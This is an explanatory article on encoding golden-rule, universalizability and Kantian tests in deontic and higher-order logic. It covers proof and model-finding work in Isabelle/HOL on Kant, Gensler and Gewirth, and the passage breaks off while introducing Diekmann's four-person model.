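# Golden-rule and universalizability tests written in logic for ethical reasoning software

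## What role-reversal tests ask and which logics can state them

Golden-rule and universalizability tests assess an action by changing who does it, whom it affects, or how many people do it. Parents use them with children ("what if everyone did that?"), religious traditions teach versions of them, and Immanuel Kant made one the supreme principle of morality. Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have also written such tests in formal logic, which is exact enough for a computer to check whether a conclusion follows. One aim is to build software that can assess a proposed action and show the proof behind its verdict. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) adds Kant's rule as an axiom to a program that constructs proofs, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) offers a newer logic for the same rule.

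Logic suits these tests because they check for consistency. Someone who fails one holds two judgments, plans or wishes that are inconsistent with each other. The tests differ in which two things must be consistent, and it is easy to mistake an encoding of one test for an encoding of another.

### One lie, three questions

Anna needs money and considers asking Ben for a loan, promising to repay it though she knows she never could. The case comes from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, and nearly everyone who writes about his universalizability test works through it.

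The golden rule tests an action by whether the person doing it would accept having it done to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule* gives the familiar wording, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you," and a negative "silver rule" against doing what one would not have done to oneself. A book chapter also titled *The Golden Rule* gives a third wording that works better for logic: treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation. This version bans a combination, so Anna may not both lie to Ben and withhold her consent to being lied to if she were in Ben's place. She can comply by telling the truth or, oddly, by sincerely consenting to be lied to.

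Universalizability requires a person to make the same moral judgment about everyone in the same position. If Anna judges that she may lie to Ben, she must also judge that anyone in her position may lie, including a stranger who would be lying to her. The requirement does not depend on what she wants or on what would happen if everyone lied. A person who thinks that all needy borrowers may deceive all lenders satisfies it.

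Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits acting only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a universal law. Anna now has to imagine that everyone in her position makes the same false promise, and ask whether her plan would still work. It would not, because lenders would not believe such promises.

A borrower who consents to being swindled passes the golden rule but still fails Kant's test, because his consent does not make lenders believe him. Kleingeld (2023) generalizes the contrast in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*. The golden rule judges actions by the preferences of whoever applies it, so a masochist and a misanthrope may get different answers, whereas Kant's formula judges maxims and should give everyone the same answer. The golden rule also yields no duties to oneself. Kleingeld adds that it yields only duties to refrain, but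 that is true of the negative wording Kant discussed, not of "do unto others".

### Maxims and the steps of Kant's test

A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, it has the form "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is an act, C is a type of circumstance and E is an end. In this form, Anna's maxim is "I will falsely promise repayment when I need money and cannot repay it, in order to get the money."

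Philosophers disagree about whether a maxim must include the agent's end, which matters when designing a data format for maxims. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that it must, because the test examines whether the agent's reasons are sufficient, so the maxim has to include them. Kleingeld replies that Kant's own maxims often don't include an end, such as the maxim of letting no insult go unavenged.

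The Stanford entry follows the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in reading the formula as a procedure:

1. State the maxim of the proposed action.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, under which everyone in those circumstances acts that way.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world governed by that law.
4. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

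A maxim that passes every step is permissible. Failure at step 3 is a contradiction in conception and gives a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions based on inclination. Failure at step 4 is a contradiction in the will and gives an imperfect duty, which requires a person to do something sometimes and to some extent.

Anna's maxim fails at step 3. If everyone deceives whenever it benefits them, and everyone knows this, no practice of promising can exist. Her plan needs that practice, because Ben has to believe her promise. She is therefore trying to conceive of a world in which the practice both exists and does not exist.

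The usual example for step 4 is a man who never helps anyone. A world without help is conceivable. But in the reconstruction of the argument that Millgram (2003) gives in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, an agent cannot know now which ends he will adopt later, and human beings keep adopting ends they cannot reach alone. Kant holds that whoever rationally wills an end also wills the necessary means within his power, so the man is committed to help being available while willing a world that has none.

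Kleingeld shows that this contradiction can arise in two ways, depending on how the maxim is worded. The long form, "I shall never help others, but I shall want help when I need it", contradicts its own universal version. The short form, "I shall never help others", leads to a contradiction only with the added premise that rational beings will the means to their ends. The verdict is the same for both, but a program given the short form must get that premise from another source.

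Neither step depends on whether Anna would like the imagined world. John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of universal wrongdoing. Korsgaard points out that one could still speak of a "contradiction" on Mill's reading by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences, but that definition would assume the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to establish.

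### Which contradiction?

Kant says that immoral maxims contradict themselves when universalized, but he does not specify in what sense. Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of this contradiction and grants that his texts contain language that supports each.

On the logical reading, a maxim fails step 3 when the act becomes impossible once everyone does it. False promising fits this reading well because promising is a practice, a kind of action that exists only while people generally keep its rules. Killing does not depend on a practice. Korsgaard considers the maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. A world where everyone does this is horrible but conceivable, so the maxim passes step 3. Paul Dietrichson, an earlier defender of the logical reading, left a similar case to step 4. Korsgaard objects that step 4 produces the looser, unenforceable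 kind of duty, and the duty not to murder a child is neither loose nor unenforceable. Kleingeld denies that a prohibition found at step 4 has to be a loose one.

On the teleological reading, instincts and types of action have natural purposes, and a maxim fails if, as a universal law, it would leave an instinct or type of action ill-suited to its purpose. Kant argues in this way against suicide from self-love, because self-love would then destroy the life it is meant to further. But suicide is also a difficult case for this reading. A person who wants to die has no plans that rely on a working instinct of self-preservation, and can will that the instinct and its purpose both disappear. His maxim doesn't commit him to the purpose that nature supposedly set.

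Korsgaard prefers the practical reading, which looks at the purpose in the maxim. A maxim fails through a practical contradiction when the act would no longer achieve the agent's purpose in the universalized world. Anna wants money, but in that world false promises no longer produce any. This reading also explains why charity passes. F. H. Bradley had objected that "succor the poor" would undermine itself if everyone followed it, since no poor would remain. On the practical reading there is no contradiction, because ending poverty fulfils the giver's purpose.

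The practical reading also rules out some violent acts. A man who murders a rival to get a job wants to hold the job securely, and he could not if murder were the standard way of filling vacancies. Korsgaard concedes that the reading does not rule out killing out of hatred or for revenge, because the killer wants one immediate result and would still get it if everyone acted the same way. Kleingeld adds a worse case, the maxim of killing a few people without their consent whenever this saves more. Universal adoption of this maxim would further its purpose, so the practical reading permits it.

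Kleingeld instead looks for a contradiction between willing the maxim (or what any rational being must will) and willing the maxim as a universal law. Other scholars defend the older readings. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of teleology in Kant and that the logical reading is closer to the text than hers. Samuel Kahn's *Defending the Traditional Interpretations of Kant's Formula of a Law of Nature* (2019) upholds all three against Kleingeld and several other critics. A programmer encoding "Kant's test" therefore has to choose among interpretations that scholars still defend, and the choice affects the verdicts on killing.

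### Four pieces of notation

Quantifiers express "everyone" and "someone". The sentence that everyone in need makes a lying promise is

∀x (Need(x) → Lie(x)),

read "for every x, if x is in need, x lies". With ∃ in place of ∀, a formula says that at least one x fits. The arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, false only when the first part is true and the second false. The formula is therefore true in a world where nobody is in need, and this is how logic treats Bradley's case: where there are no poor, everyone trivially helps all the poor there are.

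Possible worlds are complete ways things could be. The formula ◇p means that p is true in at least one world that counts as possible, and □p that it is true in all of them. Let U stand for the quantified sentence above and Paid(anna) for "Anna gets money by her false promise". The practical reading of step 3 then comes to

¬◇(U ∧ Paid(anna)),

or: in no possible world does everyone in need lie and Anna still get her money. The logical reading puts Lie(anna) where Paid(anna) stands, because on that reading the promise itself has become impossible. Two interpretations of Kant here differ by a single predicate.

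Deontic logic adds an operator O for obligation. In the standard system that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes, O p is true at a world when p holds in every world that is acceptable from its standpoint. An act is forbidden if O ¬p holds and permitted if it does not. Obligation therefore works like "all" and permission like "some", with acceptable worlds in place of persons. Unlike a statement of necessity, O p does not imply p, since people break their obligations. The system also assumes that at least one world is always acceptable, so O p and O ¬p cannot both hold.

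*Automated Kantian Ethics* reads the dyadic operator O{A|B} as "A is obligated in the context B". The operator seems well suited to maxims, since the act can go on the left of the bar and the circumstances on the right.

### Why a conditional obligation is no ordinary "if"

Suppose that Anna ought to repay Ben, and that if she does not, she ought to apologize. Neither ¬Repay → O Apologize nor O(¬Repay → Apologize) adequately expresses the second duty. If Anna does repay, ¬Repay → O Apologize is true simply because ¬Repay is false. But so is ¬Repay → O Burn, which makes it her duty to burn Ben's house down if she defaults. O(¬Repay → Apologize) is true because Anna repays in all acceptable worlds, so the part in brackets holds in every one of them. O(¬Repay → Burn) is true for the same reason.

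Roderick Chisholm turned this difficulty into a puzzle with four statements in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Translated directly into standard deontic logic, the first two yield O Tell and the last two yield O ¬Tell, and the system does not allow both. Giving the two conditionals the same form removes the contradiction, but then one of the four statements follows from another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions into several families, some of which change the operators, some the connective "if", and some add agents or time. The contradiction is serious for software because anything follows from it, so a prover given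 the direct translation could prove any verdict.

Dyadic logic treats the conditional duty as a unit. On Bengt Hansson's early account from 1969, O{A|B} is true when A holds in all the best of the worlds where B holds. To judge what Anna owes Ben after defaulting, one compares only worlds in which she defaults. In the best of those, she apologizes and the house stays up.

The dyadic operator raises the question of when a conditional obligation yields an unconditional one. Factual detachment infers O A from B and O{A|B}, while deontic detachment infers it from O B and O{A|B}. Accepting both without limits brings back Chisholm's clash. Factual detachment alone has an ugly consequence, which James Forrester pointed out in 1984. If a man who is going to kill his mother ought to kill her gently, then the fact that he will kill her gives him a duty to do so gently. Many logicians who favour the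 dyadic operator therefore allow factual detachment only when B is settled and can no longer be avoided.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed the dyadic logic that *Automated Kantian Ethics* uses. Instead of ranking worlds, it has a function, *ob*, that assigns to each context the propositions obligatory in it. *A Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, by Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, lists the five conditions on this function. Under one of them, whatever is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible. So if Anna ought to keep her word whenever she has given it, she ought to keep it even when a life depends on her breaking it. Hansson's account lets the duty lapse in that case if she breaks her word in the best worlds where the case arises. Developers who build on Carmo and Jones's logic must write such exceptions into the context by hand or get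 them from elsewhere, for example from default logic, which lets new facts cancel earlier conclusions.

### Proofs, countermodels and model checking

Take Anna's maxim again, with four premises:

1. ∀x (Need(x) → Lie(x)). Everyone in need lies.
2. If premise 1 holds, then ∀x (Need(x) → ¬Believed(x)). Where everyone in need lies, no one in need finds belief.
3. ∀x (Paid(x) → Believed(x)). Only a believed promise brings in money.
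4. Need(anna). Anna is in need.

¬Paid(anna) follows from these premises in a few steps. Premises 1 and 2 imply that nobody in need is believed. Anna is in need (premise 4), and nobody gets money without being believed (premise 3). A theorem prover finds or checks derivations like this one, and its result holds in every situation where the premises are true, however many people are involved.

Without premise 2, the conclusion no longer follows. This can be shown with a countermodel, a situation where the remaining premises are true and the conclusion is false. A countermodel with one person is enough, in which Anna is in need, lies, is believed and gets paid. Programs called model finders search for such situations automatically. Millgram observes a real counterpart in airlines, which routinely publish schedules they know they cannot keep, while passengers go on believing the schedules and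 planning around them.

Model checking is a more modest task, in which the computer works out whether a formula is true in one situation that someone has described in full. Suppose that Anna and Carl are both in need and only Anna lies. Premise 1 is then false, because Carl is in need but does not lie. The answer is quick and certain, but it holds only for that situation.

Benzmüller and his co-authors translated Carmo and Jones's logic into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation follows from the translated conditions. They then gave Chisholm's four sentences, in dyadic form, to Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, which returned a model with two worlds. In world i₁ Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in world i₂, the actual one, he does neither. The model makes {i₁} obligatory in the context {i₁, i₂}, so Jones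 ought to go. It also makes {i₁} obligatory in the context {i₁}, so he ought to tell them if he goes, and {i₂} obligatory in the context {i₂}, so he ought not to tell them if he stays at home. All four sentences are true at i₂, which proves them consistent. *Automated Kantian Ethics* applies the same tools to Kant's rule. Its tests are sentences that a faithful version of the theory should or should not imply, and Isabelle looks for a proof or a countermodel of each.

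### What an encoding has to supply

Someone has to describe Anna's act before any of these programs can test it, because none of them starts from her own account of her situation. "Promise falsely when in need" and "say some words to Ben on a Tuesday" can both accurately describe what she does, and a narrow enough description will pass almost any test. This problem is known as tailoring.

The encoding must also be able to generalize the description. For the golden rule, it swaps Anna and Ben and keeps the rest of the situation fixed. Universalizability needs a quantifier over everyone who shares the relevant features, and the Formula of Universal Law needs a world in which all of them act on the maxim.

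A test must also define what counts as failure. An agent fails the golden rule by doing something to another person without consenting to the same thing being done to them in a similar situation, and fails universalizability by judging like cases differently. For Kant's formula, failure may be an impossible act, an act ill-suited to its natural purpose, a purpose that is defeated, or a conflict between two things willed, depending on which interpretation of Kant the programmer follows.

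The proof also relies on background facts, which are non-moral statements. Premise 2 above is one of them, and the airline example casts doubt on it. Millgram says a Kantian could respond by treating the premise as empirical and letting her moral conclusions depend on human psychology, in which case some lies that people go on believing may be permissible. Or she could treat it as a standard for reasoners, who ought to stop believing once a practice of lying is obvious, whether or not they do. Millgram leans towards the second response as more Kantian. A theorem prover returns the same proof under either reading of the premise.

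## The same verdict for every person: universalizability and the golden rule as logic

Moshe Kroy published one of the earliest attempts to put Kant's rule into deontic logic in the journal *Kant-Studien* in 1976. At its centre, as *Automated Kantian Ethics* restates it, is the principle that an act permissible for someone is permissible for everyone. Write P p for "it is permissible that p", which is short for ¬O ¬p, and A(x) for "x does A". The principle is then

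∃x P A(x) → ∀x P A(x).

Suppose that Anna may make her false promise, while Carl, who is just as short of money, may not make one. Anna's case makes the left side of the formula true and Carl's makes the right side false, so the two judgments together contradict it. The formula also extends a ban on one person to everyone, because if anyone were permitted, all would be. A theorem prover can therefore detect special pleading ("lying is wrong, but I may do it") as a contradiction. Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic has models in which Anna may lie and Carl may not, and adding Kroy's formula as an axiom rules out those models.

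The formula rules out nothing else. It is true whether everybody may lie or nobody may. Given that Carl may not lie, a prover can derive that Anna may not either, but someone has to supply the verdict on Carl. No prover can show from the formula alone that any act is wrong, whether false promising or murder. Kroy's version passed only two of the eight tests in *Automated Kantian Ethics*.

Kroy's formula also depends on which descriptions of an act A can stand for. A surgeon may cut a patient open, and by the formula everyone else may as well, unless the description includes the surgeon's training and the patient's consent. But if descriptions can include circumstances, they can also include names. Let A(x) be "if x is Anna, x lies". Carl satisfies this whatever he does, because he isn't Anna, so it is permissible for him. For Anna, it amounts to lying. The formula then holds even in a situation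 where Anna may lie and Carl may not, which is the exception Kroy's principle should exclude.

### Universal properties and similar acts

The logician and moral philosopher Harry Gensler closed this gap in *Formal Ethics* (1996) by counting only universal properties, which he defines as non-evaluative properties that one can describe without proper names or pointing words like "I" or "this". Being a false promise to a trusting lender is a universal property of Anna's act, but being Anna's act is not, because describing it requires her name. Being wrong is not a universal property either, because it is evaluative, and two acts shouldn't count as different merely because someone has judged them differently.

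Two acts are exactly similar if they have all their universal properties in common. No two acts in the real world are that much alike, so the notion is used for imagined cases. Two acts are relevantly similar if the reasons that make one wrong, or all right, also apply to the other. To compare real cases, people have to agree on what those reasons are. Exact similarity requires no such agreement, so it is much easier to use in a proof.

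In paraphrase, Gensler's four axioms are:

- **Rationality.** People ought to be consistent in what they believe, will and do, unless they cannot or the results would be disastrous.
- **Ends and means.** Whoever is set on an end, and believes that it requires a certain means, must be set on the means too.
- **Prescriptivity.** Moral judgments commit people in practice. Whoever thinks she ought to do something must do it, and whoever thinks an act all right must consent to it.
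- **Universalizability.** If an act is all right, it has some universal property that makes every act with that property all right, in actual and imagined cases alike.

Prescriptivity and universalizability come from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who had built his own moral theory on the pair. In symbols, with R(a) for "act a is all right", F for a universal property (possibly a very long conjunction of them) and □ for "in every actual or imagined case", the last axiom is

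R(a) → ∃F [F(a) ∧ □∀b (F(b) → R(b))].

It follows that exactly similar acts deserve the same verdict. Suppose a is all right and b is exactly similar to it. By the axiom, a has some universal property F, and any act with F is all right. Since b has every universal property that a has, b has F and is all right too. The proof doesn't require knowing which property F is.

Anna can no longer write her own name into the test. She can still describe herself in great detail, as a left-handed borrower with two cats and a birthday in March, since these are universal properties. But this doesn't help her when the test compares exactly similar acts, because the imagined borrower who lies to her has all the same properties.

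### From acting to consenting

Gensler derives the golden rule from these axioms. If a is Anna's lie to Ben, then a* is an imagined act in which the two have changed places, so that someone with all of Anna's universal properties lies to Anna, who has all of Ben's. The two acts differ only in the identity of the persons, which is not a universal property.

1. Anna does a.
2. If she is consistent, she thinks a all right. By prescriptivity, the thought that a is wrong would commit her to not doing it.
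3. The acts a and a* are exactly similar, by construction.
4. If she is consistent and thinks a all right, she thinks a* all right, by universalizability.
5. If she is consistent and thinks a* all right, she consents to a*, by prescriptivity again.
6. So if she is consistent and does a, she consents to a*.

Step 2 requires more than avoiding contradictions, because Anna might lie without having any view on whether lying is all right. Gensler's idealized consistent person also believes whatever follows from what she accepts, so by acting she accepts that her act is all right. An amoralist who refuses to use moral words can reject the derivation here, but only by rejecting prescriptivity or the idealization.

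Step 5 would fail if consenting to something meant wanting it. A chess player thinks it all right for her opponent to beat her, though she doesn't want it to happen. She consents in the sense that she accepts it and has no complaint if it happens.

The axiom of rationality turns the conclusion into an obligation. With Do(a) and Consent(a*) for the two halves of line 6, it says

O ¬(Do(a) ∧ ¬Consent(a*)).

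The obligation rules out doing a while not consenting to a*, but it doesn't rule out either one alone. If Anna lies and doesn't consent to a*, it does not follow that she ought not to lie. A model with two worlds shows this. She lies and does not consent in the actual world, but lies and consents in the only acceptable world. The forbidden pair is absent from the acceptable world, so the obligation holds, yet O ¬Do(a) is false because she lies there too. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that any particular act is wrong. A programmer who wants "do not lie" as output has to add a premise that fixes Anna's attitudes, for example that she will keep refusing to consent whatever she does.

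A data format for the rule also has to distinguish ¬Consent(a*), which means that Anna lacks the attitude of consent, from Consent(¬a*), which means that she positively accepts the act's not happening. Ordinary speech doesn't separate the two. Someone who has never thought about the reversed case doesn't consent to it, but doesn't object to it either. Under the idealization this person is already inconsistent, because a perfectly consistent agent would have drawn the conclusion. A program that reads an empty field as refusal will therefore report violations by people who have not been asked.

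Gensler wrote a teaching program, LogiCola, to accompany his textbook *Introduction to Logic*. It drills students in translations and proofs, and its exercises extend to deontic logic and to a logic of belief with symbols for believing, willing and being rational. These exercises cover the general logic needed for steps 2 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 need imagined cases and quantifiers over universal properties, which the textbook covers in a later chapter on formalized ethics and LogiCola's exercises don't appear to include. The program checks a student's steps in set problems but doesn't take a situation and return a verdict.

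### The masochist and the judge

Two old counterexamples to the proverb test whether the derived rule improves on it. A masochist wants Xavier to hurt him, so under the proverb, taken literally, he should hurt Xavier. A judge would rather not go to prison, so under the same literal reading she should release the man she has just convicted. Kant gave a version of the second case in the *Groundwork*, remarking that a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge who punishes him.

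Gensler illustrates the mistake with a monkey who pulls a fish out of the river because he wouldn't like to be stuck in the water. The monkey imagines himself in the fish's place but keeps his own needs. A "same situation" clause corrects this, but one can still ask the question in two ways that lead to different answers.

| Question | Masochist and Xavier | Judge and convicted man |
|---|---|---|
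| What do I want for myself? | He should hurt Xavier. | She should release the man. |
| What would I want if I were in the other's place? | He should not hurt Xavier, who hates pain. | She should release the man, who wants to go free. |
| Do I now consent to this act in a case where I am in the other's place? | He may not hurt Xavier while refusing to let anyone hurt him in a case where he hates pain. | She may sentence the man if she accepts prison for herself in a case where she has committed his crime. |

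Gensler's rule uses the question in the bottom row. The judge considers the imagined case with her present beliefs, including the belief that such a criminal endangers others. She can accept being imprisoned in that case, even though she would hate it once there. The act therefore belongs to the imagined world and the consent to the actual one. Someone who encodes the rule so that both are evaluated in the imagined world gets the middle row instead, which would require the judge to free everyone.

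Gensler makes the same point about a drug addict who begs a friend to steal pills for her. Most of us would want the pills if we were addicted, but our present wish is that our friends would refuse. One critic replied that Gensler should blame the rule's wording, not the reader who asks the wrong question. If "treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation" allows the wrong answer, the rule itself should include the word "currently". This criticism is right for software, because a program can only apply the rule as written. Gensler's derivation already includes this condition, since lines 5 and 6 concern the attitudes Anna has when she acts.

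The bottom row also differs in what follows from a clash. Suppose the judge refuses to accept prison for herself in the reversed case, or to be the next victim of a dangerous man whom a judge set free. Then she fails the test whether she sentences the defendant or releases him, because the rule applies to everyone her act affects. She can restore consistency only by changing one of these two attitudes, and the rule does not determine which.

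A sufficiently sincere masochist passes the test for the same reason. If he accepts being tortured even in a case where he hates pain as much as Xavier does, he is consistent. Gensler replies that consistency leads reliably to right action only when combined with other things, such as knowledge, imagination and desires that are not themselves defective. Critics answer that calling the masochist's desires defective relies on ordinary moral principles, so the golden rule cannot be the foundation of those principles. Gensler doesn't claim that it is. He presents the rule as a consistency principle that works alongside principles such as "it is wrong to steal" without competing with them. The theorem supports his view, since it contains no verdict on any act, but the critics are still right that the rule cannot be the foundation of moral principles.

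A more radical objection is that nobody can follow the rule, because it requires people to imagine themselves accurately in someone else's place. If Anna had exactly Ben's experiences, including his reactions, there would be no Anna left to do the imagining. If she kept something of herself, she wouldn't be having Ben's experiences. And if she only had to imagine the features she believes are relevant, the rule would no longer require accuracy. This objection concerns how well people can apply the rule more than it concerns the derivation, where a* is an imagined case with certain properties and Anna has to take an attitude to it, but doesn't have to live through it. The derivation does assume that a case in which Anna has all of Ben's universal properties is different from the actual case, even though no universal property distinguishes them. Some metaphysicians deny that such differences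 exist.

### What every agent must want

Under Gensler's rule, the verdict depends on what people happen to consent to. Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to remove this dependence in *Reason and Morality* (1978) by arguing from what every agent has to want. Anyone, even a masochist, needs freedom and well-being to act for any purpose. Gewirth argued from this for his Principle of Generic Consistency, which says that every agent must accept that all agents have a right to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes the principle, "loosely speaking", as an emendation of the golden rule.

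In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, using the same Carmo and Jones logic as *Automated Kantian Ethics*. Interest in Gewirth came partly from András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle as a mathematical safeguard on artificial general intelligence. If the principle follows from agency alone, any system that recognizes itself as an agent would have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

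Gewirth's argument is hard to write in logic because it is in the first person: I act for a purpose, I need freedom, I have a right to it. Ordinary logic has names and variables but no first person. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore borrow from the philosopher of language David Kaplan, whose logic treats the meaning of a sentence as a function that gives a proposition for each context of use. "I am in debt" has one such meaning, but it yields a proposition about Anna when Anna speaks and one about Ben when Ben speaks. Kaplan's contexts include a speaker, a place, a time and a world. In their encoding, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller keep only the speaker, Agent(c), and the world, World(c), and translate "I" as Agent(c).

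A sentence is valid in the ordinary sense if it is true in every context and at every world. It is indexically valid, which is weaker, if it is true in every context at the world of that context. Kaplan's example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone utters it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere. Isabelle confirmed that ordinary validity implies indexical validity, and Nitpick found a counterexample to the converse with one context and two worlds. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, use indexical validity for what Gewirth called "dialectical necessity", the status of claims that each agent must accept from her own point of view. They write □ᴰ φ for "φ is true in every context", which they read as "φ is true a priori".

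### The argument in six steps

With Anna as the speaker, the encoded argument is meant to run like this:

1. Anna acts for some purpose, which makes her an agent, and the purpose is good in her eyes.
2. Every purpose requires freedom and well-being, and whatever a good purpose requires is good too. So her freedom and well-being are good in her eyes.
3. If something possible is a priori good for someone, it ought to be the case, on the condition that it is good in this way.
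4. The condition is settled, so the conditional duty becomes an unconditional one: Anna's freedom and well-being ought to be the case.
5. Whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible. So Anna's freedom and well-being ought to be possible.
6. They are possible exactly when nobody interferes with them. So nobody ought to interfere, and by definition this is what it means for Anna to have a right to them.

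Steps 1 and 2 rest on premises that Gewirth stated. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add the premises behind steps 3, 5 and 6 to complete the proof. Step 5 strengthens Kant's "ought implies can" to "ought implies ought to can", which is closer to how Gewirth describes obligation. They also added an axiom that agency is essential, so anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them. Step 4 is an instance of the restricted factual detachment described earlier. It requires freedom and well-being to be contingent, because in Carmo and Jones's logic nothing that holds in all possible worlds can be a duty. Isabelle checks the full proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second.

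### From "I" to "every agent"

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller proved two versions of the conclusion. Write Agt(x) for "x is an agent" and Right(x) for "x has a right to freedom and well-being". The weak version is that in every context C,

Agt(Agent(C)) → Right(Agent(C)).

The proof picks an arbitrary context C, lets "I" be its speaker, goes through the six steps and then generalizes over C. This generalization moves from "I" to "every agent" by the ordinary rule that what holds of an arbitrary object holds of all. Gewirth insisted that no universal moral principle should enter at this point, and *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented source file, concludes that the proof meets his requirement.

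But the weak version gives each speaker only her own claim. From Anna's point of view Anna has a right, and from Ben's point of view Ben has one, but it doesn't follow that Anna must accept Ben's. Similarly, two people who each say "I come first" make the same claim in every context, but they don't agree on who comes first.

The strong version, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added in April 2019, is that in every context C,

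∀x (Agt(x) → Right(x)).

Here the proof picks an arbitrary context and, separately, an arbitrary individual, who need not be the speaker. The comments in the file still call this individual "I", but the formulas no longer use the first person. The theorem does imply that Anna must accept Ben's right. Ben takes himself to be an agent, and because agency is essential, he is also an agent from Anna's point of view. He then has the right from her point of view, so she must accept that nobody ought to interfere with his freedom and well-being. The 2019 conference paper states the weak theorem in its text but prints the proof of the strong one, so a reader can easily take them for the same result.

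The step to other people is short in both proofs because they share the axiom behind step 3, which covers every agent in every context. From Anna's point of view, then, what is a priori good for Ben already ought to be the case. If the axiom covered only the speaker, so that each person had to accept only the duties arising from her own good, the weak proof would still work, but the strong one would lose the line that turns Ben's good into a duty for Anna to recognize. The final generalization uses only logic, as Gewirth wanted, but the impartiality comes from an earlier premise that he never stated.

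### A premise that proves too much

That premise has a worse problem. In symbols, for every state of affairs φ and every individual a, it is

◇φ → O{φ | □ᴰ Good(a, φ)}.

*Theory GewirthArgument* presents the axiom as the weakest premise that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could find for the purpose. Although the duty applies only if φ is a priori good for a, the axiom implies that every possible state of affairs is a priori good for everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O{A|B} can be true only if A and B are true together in at least one world. The axiom asserts the conditional duty for every possible φ, so for each such φ, □ᴰ Good(a, φ) must be true in some world. Because □ᴰ Good(a, φ) says that something holds in every context, it has the same truth value in all worlds, and so it is true in all of them.

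The published proof depends on this. The line that gives Anna something a priori good cites the axiom, the possibility of her freedom and well-being, and the condition on O. No later line uses the premise that she acts for a purpose. The proof therefore does not need the premise Gewirth's argument starts from, and the same steps prove that individuals who never act also have a right.

The same steps also lead to the opposite conclusion. It is possible for Anna to lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is a priori good for her, and by step 4 she ought to lack them. Nitpick could not expose this, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows opposite duties to hold together without contradiction. The two-world model it found, in which all the axioms are true, shows only that the axioms are consistent.

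To repair the axiom, it is enough to assert the conditional duty only where φ really is a priori good for a. The proof then depends on Anna's acting, as Gewirth intended. Since agency is essential, she acts for some purpose in every context, and that purpose is good in her eyes and requires her freedom and well-being. Both are therefore good for her in every context, and the rest of the proof follows as before, in both versions. The opposite conclusion no longer follows. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2026) still contains the axiom in its original form.

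The repair does not answer Alasdair MacIntyre's objection to Gewirth in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming to need something is different from claiming a right to it. The encoding gets from one claim to the other through its obligation operator, which applies to states of affairs and does not record who has the obligation. At step 3, the comment beside the formula describes it as Anna's duty to pursue her own freedom and well-being. One line later, the comment calls the obligation "other-directed", although the formula still states only that her freedom and well-being ought to be the case. In a logic that recorded whose duty it was, getting from "I ought to" to "others ought to let me" would require a separate premise, and MacIntyre's objection would apply to that premise.

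Step 6 relies on an axiom that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is no longer possible in any situation still open. This notion of interference is unusual, because if an earthquake makes it impossible for Ben to be free and well, it follows that somebody interfered. The axiom cannot simply drop the inference from impossibility to interference, because Carmo and Jones's logic lets one replace a statement inside an obligation with an equivalent statement but not with a mere consequence. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also made the axiom valid in the ordinary sense, which is stronger than indexical validity. With only indexical validity, neither the theorem provers nor the model finders could settle whether the proof still worked.

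Anna's case depends on the other half of the axiom. Her false promise costs Ben some money, but he can still be free and well afterwards, so under the encoding she has not interfered with his freedom and well-being. In the strong version with the repaired axiom, she can therefore accept his right and still take out the loan.

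## Swapping the persons in a modelled world

Gewirth's proof is about agents in general and doesn't cover what any particular person owns or loses. In *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, Diekmann (2023) describes a world with four people, and Isabelle computes how an action turns out for each of them, whoever performs it. The document, written in German, is mainly an introduction to modelling in Isabelle. Diekmann calls its ethical part a personal, "extensional" interpretation of Kant. In logic, extensional means that things with the same external properties count as equal, so two functions that give the same output for every input are one function.

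### Worlds, actions and maxims

In Diekmann's "number world", Alice, Bob, Carol and Eve each own a whole number of units, which is negative if they are in debt. An action is a pair of worlds, one before and one after. The pair doesn't record who acted or why.

An intended action is a function that takes an actor and a world and returns either a new world or a failure. For example, "take 5 from whoever owns 10" fails if the actor is the one who owns 10, or if two people own 10. A failed attempt leaves the world unchanged.

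Diekmann uses "maxim" to mean a standard for judging actions, rather than a principle to act on, as in Kant. It takes a person and an action and returns true if the action is good from that person's standpoint. For instance, the maxim of individual progress returns true if the person owns at least as much after the action as before. Diekmann's "intended action" is closer to Kant's maxim, though it doesn't include a purpose.

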